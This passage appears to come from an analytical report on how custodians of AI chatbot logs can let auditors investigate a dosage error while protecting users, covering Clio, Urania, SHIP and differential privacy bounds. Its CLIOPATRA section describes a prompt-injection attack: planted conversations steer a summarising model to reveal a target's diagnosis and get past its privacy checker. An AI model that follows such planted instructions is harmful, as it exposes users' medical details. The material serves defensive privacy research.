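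The older logs were probably better evidence, because the filter would have hidden the behaviour the publishers wanted to study. But a limit on volume protects users only if later requests count towards it. The limit of 20 million was one of the three safeguards in January, and by March the total was 108 million.

### Contractors who read redacted chats

Companies also show transcripts to outsiders without a court order. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, in a programme called Project Lily (summarised in Constantin 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). A model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can miss unusual identifiers or remove too little when context is limited.

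The contractors don't see usernames, but they can sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including how they have used it before and hints about where they live. This undoes some of the protection that removing usernames provides. A single question about a medicine may contain few clues to who asked it, but the summary adds details from other conversations.

Redaction was apparently weaker at Meta. Smith (2025) describes *Business Insider*'s interviews with four contract workers who reviewed chats with the company's AI. They had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Four workers' accounts can't establish how often this happened, but a custodian should check what reviewers see before assuming its redaction works.

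Constantin also points to *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment in which the EU's highest court held that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. A custodian in the EU that plans to share redacted transcripts with auditors may therefore have to tell users in advance.

### Showing auditors fewer conversations

An auditor investigating the dosage error needs only a sample of the affected conversations. If 5% of all the affected conversations share a cause, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. A sample of 200 would contain about ten, which should be enough to notice a pattern. The custodian could choose one conversation from each of 200 users, leaving the other 3,800 unexposed.

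It could also withhold the rest of each user's history. This would remove many clues to identity, although one interview was enough to identify some of Li's scientists. Withholding the history would do less to hide traits, since Llama 3.3 often settled on the correct country and gender after reading 5% of a user's messages. An auditor who needs only the general pattern could instead work from a model's summaries of the conversations.

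Zaman and Garimella recommend controlled-access systems, agreements that forbid re-identification and profiling, and repeated tests of what a model can infer after redaction. A custodian could run such a test before an audit by asking an AI agent to identify the writers. At the prices that Lermen and colleagues report, 200 attempts would cost between $200 and $800. The custodian could then rewrite or withhold any conversation that the agent linked to a person. The custodian would also need to control the agent's web searches, because they could send private details to a search company.

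Passing the test would show only that one agent failed using the information it could find. The man in Ashby already knows about the bakery and the hip operation, so he wouldn't need to search.

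## Summaries of conversations written by a language model

A language model can read all 4,000 affected conversations and give auditors only a description of what they have in common. That could answer question C, which kinds of request led to the unsafe dosage advice, without anyone reading about the neighbour's bakery or her hip operation. Anthropic's system relies on telling models to leave out private details and then checking the results. Researchers at Google have built systems that add noise instead, which gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy but loses much of the detail an investigator wants.

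### How Clio works

Anthropic originally called its Insights tool Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a series of steps, which would apply to the dosage error as follows:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wanted to know. Its instructions tell it to omit private details. For the neighbour in Ashby, the answer might be "how much misoprostol to take with arthritis tablets".
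2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the answers into clusters whose numbers are close together. It uses k-means, a standard method that places a chosen number of centres among the answers and assigns each answer to the nearest one.
3. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to omit private details.
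5. Another model checks each summary for private information, and the system removes any cluster that fails.

The safety team might then see a cluster of 900 conversations titled "Dosage questions from people taking arthritis tablets". If a question has a fixed set of answers, such as whether the user mentioned another medicine, the system counts the answers without clustering. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so an audit of 4,000 is affordable.

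One group of researchers defined private information broadly, to include anything that points to a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. They considered differential privacy hard to apply to free text, so they combined several imperfect safeguards. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries.

The style of a summary greatly affects how much private information it leaks. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and phrases in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the software summarised each cluster of conversations by quoting examples, the planted text appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and filtering out such text stopped every leak, but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. This was an easy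 test for the filter, because Mehta had programmed it to recognise the planted patterns. It would not have caught a phrase like "a baker who had a hip operation in March".

Anthropic's safety staff use a version of Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check, and they can trace its results to individual accounts. They used it to find, for example, a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Only a few authorised staff can see these results. The same software can therefore serve researchers who should never identify anyone and investigators who need to, depending on which safeguards the custodian turns on.

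### Errors in the summaries

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio is accurate for questions about topics. But question C is partly about what the model did wrong, and Anthropic warns researchers not to apply the published accuracy figures to judgements of the model's behaviour.

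If a model has to name a fault in every conversation, it will always find one, however small. The summary instructions also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a cluster of correct answers without caveats may get the label "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, which makes cluster size a poor measure of how common a problem is. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If someone asked about a visa and then about misoprostol, the system might file the whole conversation under travel.

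An auditor could avoid some of these errors by allowing the answer "nothing notable" and using fixed categories for anything that needs counting. The auditor would then use the clusters to look for causes nobody had thought of. The clusters can't show that a cause is absent, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme case.

### Planting conversations to expose someone

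In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an outsider could get past all of Clio's safeguards, at least in a local copy. The attacker knows a few facts about the target, such as their age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their diagnosis. The attacker uses ordinary accounts to plant conversations similar to the one the target probably had. If the planted conversations end up in the target's cluster, they count towards the minimum size required to publish a summary, so Clio may summarise a cluster with only one genuine member. The planted conversations also contain instructions that steer the summarising model towards including the diagnosis, much as the hidden text in EchoLeak steered Copilot.

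For ethical reasons, the researchers did not attack the live system or real users. They rebuilt Clio from its published description and ran it on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. They then added synthetic medical conversations as targets, 100 in all, and attacked each in a separate run. The attacker had a list of 47 possible diseases and could decline to answer if no summary matched the known facts. The results depended heavily on which models ran the pipeline:

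| Models | Targets for which the attacker gave an answer | Answers that were correct | Correct guesses for the same targets without the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3 | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

With Claude models the attack usually failed, but the attacker could tell when it had worked. All 17 answers were correct. This is worse for the people affected than a larger number of unreliable guesses, because the attacker has good reason to act on the answers.

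Personal details start leaking in step 1. Even with Claude, the extracted answers included the disease in 49% of the target conversations and the person's age in 22%, despite instructions to leave out identifying information. Better models might omit ages more reliably. But auditors of medical advice need to know which drugs and illnesses people mentioned, so the custodian can't remove those details without losing the evidence.

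The attack works less often on larger logs, because the planted conversations are less likely to share a cluster with the target's. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed with Claude models fell from 26% in a log of 1,000 conversations to 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. That 2% was two people out of 100, and the attacker got both of their diseases right.

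The researchers separately tested Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score for privacy. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names, that age and gender are common facts, and that the illnesses were generic. These are sensible reasons to think a stranger could learn little, but they don't apply to readers like the man in Ashby, who already know something about the person.

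Human reviewers might notice an odd summary, so the researchers also tried a version of the attack that produced harmless-looking summaries. With Claude models and five known symptoms, this version exposed 25% of targets among 1,000 conversations, nearly the same share as the original attack, and again made no mistakes.

These experiments show that the safeguards can all fail together. They are weaker evidence of how often that would happen in practice, because every synthetic target had described their age, gender, symptoms and disease in one conversation, and many real users reveal less.

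### Whether the attack would work on the real system

In 2026, Anthropic commissioned the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to test the privacy of Insights. The testers received the threat model and the cluster summaries from three studies that outside researchers had designed. They had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits and the offer of more. They could not identify anyone or find any breach of the threat model.

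One cluster was linked to a popular open-source software project because the summary contained distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and change how the model writes summaries.

The test is good evidence that a capable stranger can't identify people from those particular summaries. It couldn't show whether planted conversations would have exposed someone, because the testers received finished summaries and couldn't influence them. It also didn't cover attackers with private knowledge of the target, because the threat model is limited to attackers who use only publicly available information.

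Anthropic considered whether an outsider could plant conversations in the data it studies, and judged this possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, so an outsider doesn't know when to plant them or what question the researchers will ask. The service is so busy that a random sample would leave out most of the planted conversations, and the rest would need to form a tight enough cluster and get past both automated and human review.

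Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, and people they know, can learn about a study in advance. They think Clio's privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, perhaps millions. They cite Anthropic's own report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely do this. They argue that a privacy test is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the one that seems most likely today.

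An attacker can get planted conversations into the sample by sending many of them, but can't make the target's own conversation more likely to be sampled. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations during the study period and samples 250,000 of them, or one in 400. The attacker could feasibly send the 20,000 or so conversations needed to get about 50 into the sample. But the target's conversation would still have only a one-in-400 chance of being included. If the attack then works on 2% of sampled targets, it exposes a chosen person about once in 20,000 studies.

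Anthropic is therefore probably right that the attack is impractical against a particular person in its research releases. But as Annamalai and colleagues point out, the protection comes mostly from the sampling and the size of the log. An audit of the dosage error would have neither, since the regulator would want all 4,000 affected users included. The custodian could still make planting very difficult by using only conversations from before the fault became public, when an outsider had no reason to expect an audit.

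### Summaries written from noisy keywords

Liu and colleagues designed Urania, Google Research's system with a formal privacy guarantee, so that its protection wouldn't depend on a model following instructions. It begins like Clio, with a model summarising each conversation and software turning the summary into numbers. The rest of the process is different:

1. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres, with enough noise to hide the effect of any one conversation. The software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
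2. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster, choosing from a list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. A model writes the summary of each cluster from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversations.

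The proof combines three properties of differential privacy. The ε values of the three noisy steps add up, as with any series of queries. Once the centres are fixed, each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so it can affect only one size and one set of keyword counts. The total ε is therefore the same for 10 clusters as for 4,000, a property called parallel composition. Writing the summaries doesn't increase ε because that step is post-processing.

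Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, say that this makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data, even if a conversation contains hidden instructions. That is true in the sense that the summarising model is not given any conversations. But a conversation can still affect which keywords appear, and ε determines by how much.

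Annamalai and colleagues tested this by attacking a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of possible diseases, which favours the attacker:

| Models | Correct answers at ε = 25 | Correct answers at ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 51% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 15% | 71% |
| Llama 3 | 35% | 58% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% |

The corresponding figures for Clio were all 100%. An ε of 25 allows one person's data to make an answer 72 billion times as likely, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The noise still made the attacker's answers unreliable, because it sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary. As with the 2010 census data, the noise worked much better against a known attack than the worst-case limit suggests.

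Liu and colleagues' own leak test is less informative. They ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio 200 times on small sets of synthetic conversations. Half of the sets included one sensitive medical conversation, and the researchers tried to tell from the summaries which ones did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Knop and Liu cite this gap as evidence of significantly stronger protection, but with 200 runs, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the gap could easily be luck. Annamalai and colleagues later found a much more effective attack, so the weak result against the simplified Clio also shows that a failed attack can be misleading.

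### What the noise removes

Urania's guarantee makes its summaries much less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran it on a public set of chatbot conversations and compared the topics it found with those in summaries made without noise. The ε values below include an allowance for choosing the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

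Over this range the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The sharpest effect was between the two weakest privacy settings, where the system lost 11% of its clusters but more than a third of its topic coverage. The researchers suspect that the private clustering excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't determine which. Even the strongest setting tested, ε = 5, provides a weak privacy guarantee.

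Noise can also produce false findings. If it raises the measured size of an empty cluster above the minimum, Urania assigns random keywords to the cluster, and the model writes a summary of conversations that never took place. An auditor who finds a surprising cluster would need other evidence before treating it as a cause of the fault.

A language model acting as a judge preferred Urania's summaries to the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged less than 1.4 when a model scored them separately on a scale from 1 to 5. In one example, a user had asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The ordinary title was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge may have mistaken breadth for completeness, and that people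 might notice the loss of detail more readily.

The keyword list caused the problem in that example, because it probably didn't include "Russian". A custodian auditing the dosage error could write its own list of medicines, illnesses and types of mistake. A list that doesn't draw on the log uses none of the privacy budget. But it can contain only words that someone thought of in advance, and the investigator may be looking for a cause that nobody expected.

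The alternative is to find keywords in the conversations themselves, which requires a rule for leaving out rare ones. Urania has an option for this. The software counts how many conversations contain each keyword, adds noise, and publishes the keyword only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold. With at most c keywords per conversation, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at

```
(c/ε) · ln( (e^(ε/c) − 1 + 2δ/c)  /  ((e^(ε/c) + 1) · δ/c) )
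```

rounded up to a whole number. The noise can never be larger than the threshold, so a word that nobody used can't appear.

Suppose the custodian takes one conversation from each of the 4,000 affected users and allows five keywords per conversation, with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million. The threshold is then 66. A keyword shared by 78 users has about a 95% chance of appearing. If 1% of the cases have a separate cause, such as a particular combination of medicines, 40 users share the keyword and it has about a one in 400 chance of appearing. Someone who read 200 randomly chosen transcripts would expect to see two of these cases, though they might not recognise them as a pattern. Raising ε to 5 lowers the threshold to 15, and the keyword would almost certainly appear.

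Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) try to make this loss less abrupt in *CALLIOPE*. Their system, also from Google, gives a model the keywords that pass the threshold and asks it to propose topics, instead of using k-means. It then sorts the conversations into those topics and repeats the process within each one to find subtopics. When privacy is strong, few keywords pass the threshold and the topics become broader, whereas Urania's clusters become partly random. In tests on several datasets, Urania got worse rapidly as ε fell, and Calliope's topics matched existing labels better even when ε was larger.

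If no keywords pass, Calliope's model proposes topics from general knowledge. For the dosage error, it might suggest ulcers and abortion because those are the best-known reasons to take the drug. The noisy counts would show roughly how many conversations fitted each topic, so a wrong guess would do little harm. But the list would still omit the 40 users with an unusual combination of medicines.

### A synthetic table for later questions

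Investigators often think of new questions after they see the first results, and each new run of Clio or Urania takes another look at the log. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, propose releasing one artificial dataset that can answer many later questions. Analysts first describe what they want to know. A model converts this into a set of attributes, which become the columns of a table. For the dosage error, a few rows might look like this:

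| Reason for asking | Other medicine | Error in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach ulcer | Arthritis tablets | Dose too high |
| Stomach ulcer | None mentioned | Doses too close together |
| Other | None mentioned | Dose too high |

The system then builds a tree of categories for each column, up to three levels deep, so that "arthritis tablets" might branch into particular drugs. Some categories come from the conversations and must pass a noisy threshold like the one for keywords. A model generates others that the threshold may have removed, and the system keeps those with a noisy count of at least 10. Another model sorts every conversation into the finished categories.

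Summarizing the conversations produces a real table with one row per conversation, which stays private. The software adds noise to counts of values in this table, including how often values in different columns occur together. It then generates an artificial table whose totals approximately match the noisy counts. No row in the artificial table belongs to a particular user, and anyone can query it indefinitely without using more of the privacy budget. For example, an auditor could check months later whether people who mentioned arthritis tablets were more likely to receive too high a dose.

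Chen and colleagues tested SHIP with 300 factual questions about WildChat, and compared it with Urania and two simpler tables that had only one level of categories. The figures show the percentage of questions each system answered correctly:

| ε | SHIP | Simple table, categories from the data | Simple table, categories fixed in advance | Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 35.0 | 6.0 |
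| 5 | 53.3 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 58.7 | 45.3 | 38.7 | 7.0 |

SHIP's advantage comes partly from how well its design suited the test. The questions were about proportions and comparisons, which are much easier to answer from a table than from written summaries. A model had also produced the supposedly correct answers by sorting the conversations into three levels of categories, as SHIP does, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have favoured their system. On synthetic conversations with known labels, SHIP scored between 67% and 72%, and no other system got above 33%.

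The scores didn't improve steadily as ε rose, so noise was probably not the main source of error. Sorting mistakes and unsuitable categories may have mattered more. More than a third of the answers to the WildChat questions were wrong, so a regulator couldn't rely on any single figure from the table. It would do better to get important counts directly from the custodian, with a known amount of noise.

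Rare cases disappear here too, because SHIP moves any category that fails its threshold into "other". SHIP also reproduces sequences poorly. When Chen and colleagues asked which topics each conversation passed through and in what order, the artificial table contained too many short paths and missed the longer ones, even at ε = 10. Each long sequence is rare because so many are possible, although the individual topics may be common. This is a serious weakness for studying AI agents, whose failures often depend on the order of events. If a model gives an unsafe dose only after a user has corrected it twice, a table with one column for the topic and another for the error won't show that.

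Like Urania, SHIP protects each conversation separately rather than all of a user's conversations together. For question C, the custodian can fix this by including only one conversation from each account. Calliope lets the custodian choose either kind of protection. None of the three guarantees protects conversations from the custodian's own staff. That requires other measures, such as protected hardware.

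### Google's study of image requests

Google has used Urania on its own users' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how people generate and edit images with Gemini. The researchers analysed the text of 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 without looking at any prompts or images, and reported about 800 clusters, such as restaurant menu designs and diagrams for physics lessons. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

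They report a total ε of at most 0.04 for all the published statistics, which is far stronger than the settings in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Random sampling probably accounts for much of this. An outsider doesn't know whether a given conversation was in the sample, and that uncertainty adds to the protection. If r is the share of conversations sampled, Chen and colleagues give the relationship as

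```
overall ε  =  ln( 1 + r · (e^(ε within the sample) − 1) )
```

If Google sampled one conversation in 1,000, for example, it could use an ε of 3.7 within the sample and still report 0.04 overall. Without sampling, an ε of 0.04 would add noise of up to 75 to even a single count, enough to hide a cluster of 50. An audit that includes every affected user can't lower its ε by sampling, so Google's figure doesn't show that the dosage error could be studied with equally strong privacy.

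The unit was again one conversation. For someone with 100 conversations about images, the limit could rise to 4, which corresponds to a factor of about 55. That may be acceptable for harmless requests, such as putting a cat in a football shirt, but users also upload family photographs and describe the people in them.

The researchers had deliberately given up access to the conversations, so nobody could check the results against them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues therefore treat their figures as evidence of directions and rough rankings rather than precise amounts. This is good enough for a study of popular uses, but a regulator investigating a dangerous fault would want someone to read at least a few of the original conversations and confirm that the model had sorted them correctly.

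## Questions about rare events and single users

Differential privacy works well for weekly counts because no single user makes much difference to them. But the answer to question E depends entirely on one user, and each of the 4,000 affected users adds a name to the answer to question D. Enough noise to protect these people would make both answers nearly useless. This problem follows from the definition of differential privacy, so better software can't fix it.

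### The limit on detection

Suppose a program searches the log and either flags the neighbour in Ashby as having asked about misoprostol or doesn't. If the program is differentially private, her data can have only a limited effect on the probability of any set of outputs, including the set in which it flags her. As long as the program treats a user with no data like one who never asked, this means:

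```
chance of a flag if she asked  ≤  e^ε · (chance of a flag if she did not ask)  +  δ
```

The left side is the program's detection rate, and the chance in brackets is its false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 2.7%. A δ of one in a million makes no visible difference. If the custodian used such a program to look for the 4,000 affected users among 1,000,000, it would on average flag about 10,000 unaffected users and at most 109 affected ones.

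Accepting more false alarms doesn't make the search useful. The inequality also applies to the chance of not flagging someone, so a program that found 90% of the affected users at ε = 1 would have to flag at least 725,000 other people. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this as a general tradeoff, in which any test of whether a person's data is present must have either many false positives or many false negatives.

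*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a simple method that reaches the limit. To answer whether a named person has a cancer record, the software finds the true answer and reverses it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). A custodian could do this for every account in the log. Each user's data affects only the answer about that user, so a million answers have the same ε as one. A search for the 4,000 affected users would then give these results on average:

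| ε | Chance that an answer is wrong | Affected users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 2,100 | 473,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2,920 | 268,000 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3,970 | 6,700 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4,000 | 45 | 99% |

With δ = 0, no other method can improve on the last column at the same ε, because the detection rate cannot exceed e^ε times the false-alarm rate. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the table already assumes the software recognises every unsafe answer.

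At ε = 10, the custodian would have a good list of people to warn. But anyone who asked about a single named user would also get the right answer more than 99.99% of the time, so the system would work as a surveillance tool despite its formal privacy guarantee. For this reason, Chen and colleagues limit SHIP to questions about whole datasets, and they describe retrieval from individual records as "inherently less compatible with privacy".

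Real attacks often fall well short of the limit. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an exercise in which attackers tried to work out whose genetic data had been used to train a model. At ε = 10, which in theory rules out very little, neither of the two attacks it compares identified anyone at low false-alarm rates. But that result covers one participant's data, and the model wasn't built to identify people. A tool for answering question E would use its whole ε to do so, so a custodian can't expect a similar margin of safety.

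The same limit affects questions about rare events that don't name anyone. Suppose a regulator asks whether any user received ten times the safe dose. One person's data can change the true answer from no to yes. *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) proves that a differentially private answer to such a question must be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε) in one of the two cases. At ε = 1 that is 27%, which is far too high for a question about a possible death. The custodian's own safety staff can still check the exact log.

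### Alarms that use little of the privacy budget

Question B, whether the weekly number has passed 500, is much easier to answer because a single user rarely changes the answer. For one fault, a regulator can read the answer from the noisy weekly series. But a safety team might want to watch for 1,000 possible faults, and dividing the privacy budget among that many counts would make each one too noisy.

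The sparse vector technique suits this situation, where someone asks many yes-or-no questions and expects most of the answers to be no. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, set out a version with four steps. For counts that include each user at most once, and a custodian that will stop after c alarms, it works as follows:

1. The custodian adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε (twice as wide as for a single count) to the threshold. It does this once and keeps the result secret.
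2. For each question, the custodian takes the true count and adds new noise with a scale of 4c/ε.
3. If the noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, the custodian answers yes. Otherwise it answers no. It never reveals the noisy count.
4. After c yeses, it stops answering.

With ε = 1 and c = 1, the custodian can make 1,000 checks against a threshold of 500. With at least 95% probability, every answer will be correct, except where the true count is within 50 of the threshold. A user can appear in all 1,000 counts without weakening the guarantee.

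The noes use almost none of the privacy budget because one change to the threshold can offset changes in all the counts. Suppose the custodian answers no 1,000 times. Adding the neighbour's data could raise every count by 1 and make each no slightly less likely, and together these small effects might add up to strong evidence about her. But if the threshold were also 1 higher, every no would be at least as likely as before. Moving the threshold's noise by 1 changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so even a long run of noes reveals little about her.

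A higher threshold makes a yes less likely, so this argument can't cover both kinds of answer. The noise on the counts must therefore protect the yes answers, and it grows with c, the number of alarms allowed. With c = 10 and the same ε, the margin of error rises from 50 to about 430, too large for a threshold of 500. The technique also can't detect a fault that has harmed only five people, because the noise would hide it even with c = 1.

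Small changes to the procedure can destroy the guarantee. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions and found that four did not provide the privacy their designers had claimed. One revealed the noisy count with each alarm, and two set no limit on the number of alarms. None of these three is differentially private for any finite ε. The fourth added too little noise to the counts, so with 50 alarms its true ε was about 75 times the stated value. A custodian that wants to publish the size of a fault after an alarm should therefore compute a new noisy count and deduct its ε from the budget. The custodian could also start from code with a formal proof. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) includes a computer-checked proof of the technique for questions chosen in advance.

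### Warning users without giving the auditor their names

The 4,000 affected users need a warning, but an auditor doesn't need their names to make sure they get one. The custodian can run search D itself, send each affected user a message about only their own conversation, and give the auditor a noisy count of the messages.

The message itself could still expose someone. If a notification on a locked phone mentions misoprostol, a partner or parent may see it. It would be safer to say only that an earlier answer contained a mistake and show the details after the user signs in. The search also creates a list of 4,000 accounts, which the police or a party to a lawsuit could demand. The custodian could avoid compiling the list by having the service check each person's history when they next sign in, but people who rarely use the service would then get their warning late.

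This arrangement is much less reliable when the custodian is under investigation. A provider whose model gave the bad advice may prefer a low count of victims. It could define an unsafe dose narrowly, or search only part of the log. If it found 400 people instead of 4,000, the auditor would receive a figure close to 400 with no sign that anything was wrong. An exact count from the same search would be just as misleading, so the privacy noise isn't the cause.

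A regulator can make such cheating harder, without seeing a list of names, by writing the definition of an unsafe answer itself and asking members of the public to send in their own conversations. Suppose 50 people show that they received unsafe advice, and all 50 had already received a warning. If the provider had warned only 90% of affected users, the chance that all 50 had been warned would be about 0.5%, assuming they were typical of affected users. They probably wouldn't be, because a warning makes people more likely to come forward, and people who live where abortion is a crime have good reason to stay silent.

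Test accounts would give a fairer sample. If a regulator had routinely asked the chatbot medical questions from ordinary-looking accounts, some of those accounts might have received the unsafe advice, and the regulator could check whether the warnings reached them. The provider's message could also include the regulator's contact details, so that users who wanted to give evidence could identify themselves. If the regulator still had serious doubts, it would need authorised access to individual records.

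### Searches that protect only some people

Warnings work because the affected users benefit from them, but a safety team looking for a network of scammers needs to find people who would rather stay hidden. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016) propose a form of differential privacy for such searches in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*.

They divide the people in a network into targets, such as terrorists or people with a dangerous infection, and protected people. Each person's private data is the set of their links to others. On a chat service, a shared payment card might link two accounts. An investigator can find out whether someone is a target only through a costly check, such as surveillance or a medical test, so checking everyone is impractical.

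The output of a search is a list of confirmed targets. A search satisfies ε-protected differential privacy if it meets the usual inequality, with δ = 0, for any two networks that have the same targets and differ only in the links of one protected person. Ordinary differential privacy would require the inequality to hold for changes to anyone's links. The new definition does not limit how strongly the output can depend on links between targets.

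The search starts from one known target and alternates between two steps:

1. Check everyone linked to a known target. Whenever this reveals another target, check that person's links as well, and continue until nobody is left to check. This step uses no noise.
2. Give each unchecked person a score for closeness to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share, and add Laplace noise. Check people in order, starting with the highest noisy score, until another target turns up. Then return to step 1.

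Step 1 always finds every target who is connected to the starting point through other targets. A protected person's links can't change which targets those are, so this step has an ε of 0. The investigator may check many innocent people, but they don't appear in the output.

Step 2 needs noise because an innocent person may be the only connection between two groups of targets. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of a patient who has a rare, stigmatised disease and whose uncle specialises in it. If the police arrest both the uncle and the patient's small-town doctor for fraud involving the disease, neighbours may wonder what connects the two and guess that the patient has it. With noise in the scores, the search might have reached the doctor without that link.

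A search that finds k separate groups has a total ε of (k − 1) times the ε used in each round of step 2, no matter how many people it checks. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the work, also describes a search that stops after too many unsuccessful checks. This search needs four times as much noise in the scores, plus noise in the stopping point.

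Kearns and colleagues tested the method on a network of 235,710 film actors who had appeared together and another of 956,043 authors who had written papers together. Neither network had real targets, so they simulated an infection spreading between contacts and then made some of the infected people immune, which left several groups of targets near one another. They used noise with a scale of 20, so each new group added 0.05 to ε. For the actors, the results depended on how the targets were grouped:

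| Groups of targets | Private search compared with one that used no noise |
|---|---|
| One much larger than the rest | Found nearly as many targets; e^ε levelled off at about 1.17 |
| More even in size, a few still large | Fell further behind |
| All small | Found slightly fewer, but both searches found few |

The value of e^ε stayed below 2 throughout, which is a strong guarantee. However, the simulation put the groups close together so that the network would be useful for finding them. Real scammers who avoided sharing contacts or payment cards would be harder to find, whether or not noise was added.

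The guarantee also depends on how someone defines the targets. The mathematics is the same whether the search is for accounts that run scams or for women who asked about abortion. The guarantee also does not hide whether a given person is a target. Kearns and colleagues point out that an investigator could check everybody and publish the full list of targets with an ε of 0, because such a search never uses the links. By this standard, a custodian could read all 1,000,000 users' conversations, publish the names of the 4,000 affected users, and claim perfect privacy. Protected differential privacy therefore does not protect against question E if the fact sought is what makes someone a target.

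Another drawback is that the checks themselves intrude on people's privacy, even if they stay secret. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a stronger guarantee can require more checks. They also assume that checks never give the wrong result and that outsiders can't observe them. In an interaction log, a check means reading someone's conversations. A reviewer could easily mistake a security researcher for a criminal, and the researcher would then lose all protection. If the provider suspended accounts while it reviewed them, other users might also work out who was under suspicion.

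This approach suits a search for scammers better than it suits the dosage error. The provider's usage policy already forbids scams, and innocent users have good reason to want their links to other accounts hidden. But the evidence that someone is a scammer comes largely from their conversations, which are private data. Kearns and colleagues treat a person's status as separate from their private data, and leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible when the two overlap.

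### Finding unusual records

Asif and colleagues address that open question for records that are unusual compared with the rest of the data. In their main example, a record is an anomaly if at most β records, including itself, lie within distance r of it. For a set of card payments, they chose values of β and r that made a payment anomalous if no more than 1,022 payments resembled it.

Ordinary differential privacy fails here for the same reason that it fails for question E. An isolated payment is an anomaly if it is in the data, and removing it removes the anomaly. Asif and colleagues therefore propose "sensitive privacy", which fully protects a record only if it is normal or would become normal after someone added or removed up to k records. More unusual records get progressively less protection. For a record outside the fully protected group, with n records nearby, the chance of a wrong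 answer is at most

```
e^( −ε · (β + 1 − k − n) )
```

If β is 1,022, k is 102 and a payment has no others near it, the exponent at ε = 0.1 is −92, so an error is practically impossible. In a small dataset, β is small and errors are more common. The table shows some of their results at ε = 0.1. The error columns cover records chosen at random from the range of possible values, and most of these records would be anomalies. The last column covers records in the actual data.

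| Dataset | Number of records | Error with differential privacy | Error with sensitive privacy | Share of flagged records that were anomalies, with sensitive privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 47.5% | Almost 0% | 99.6% |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 47.5% | 0.2% | 20% |
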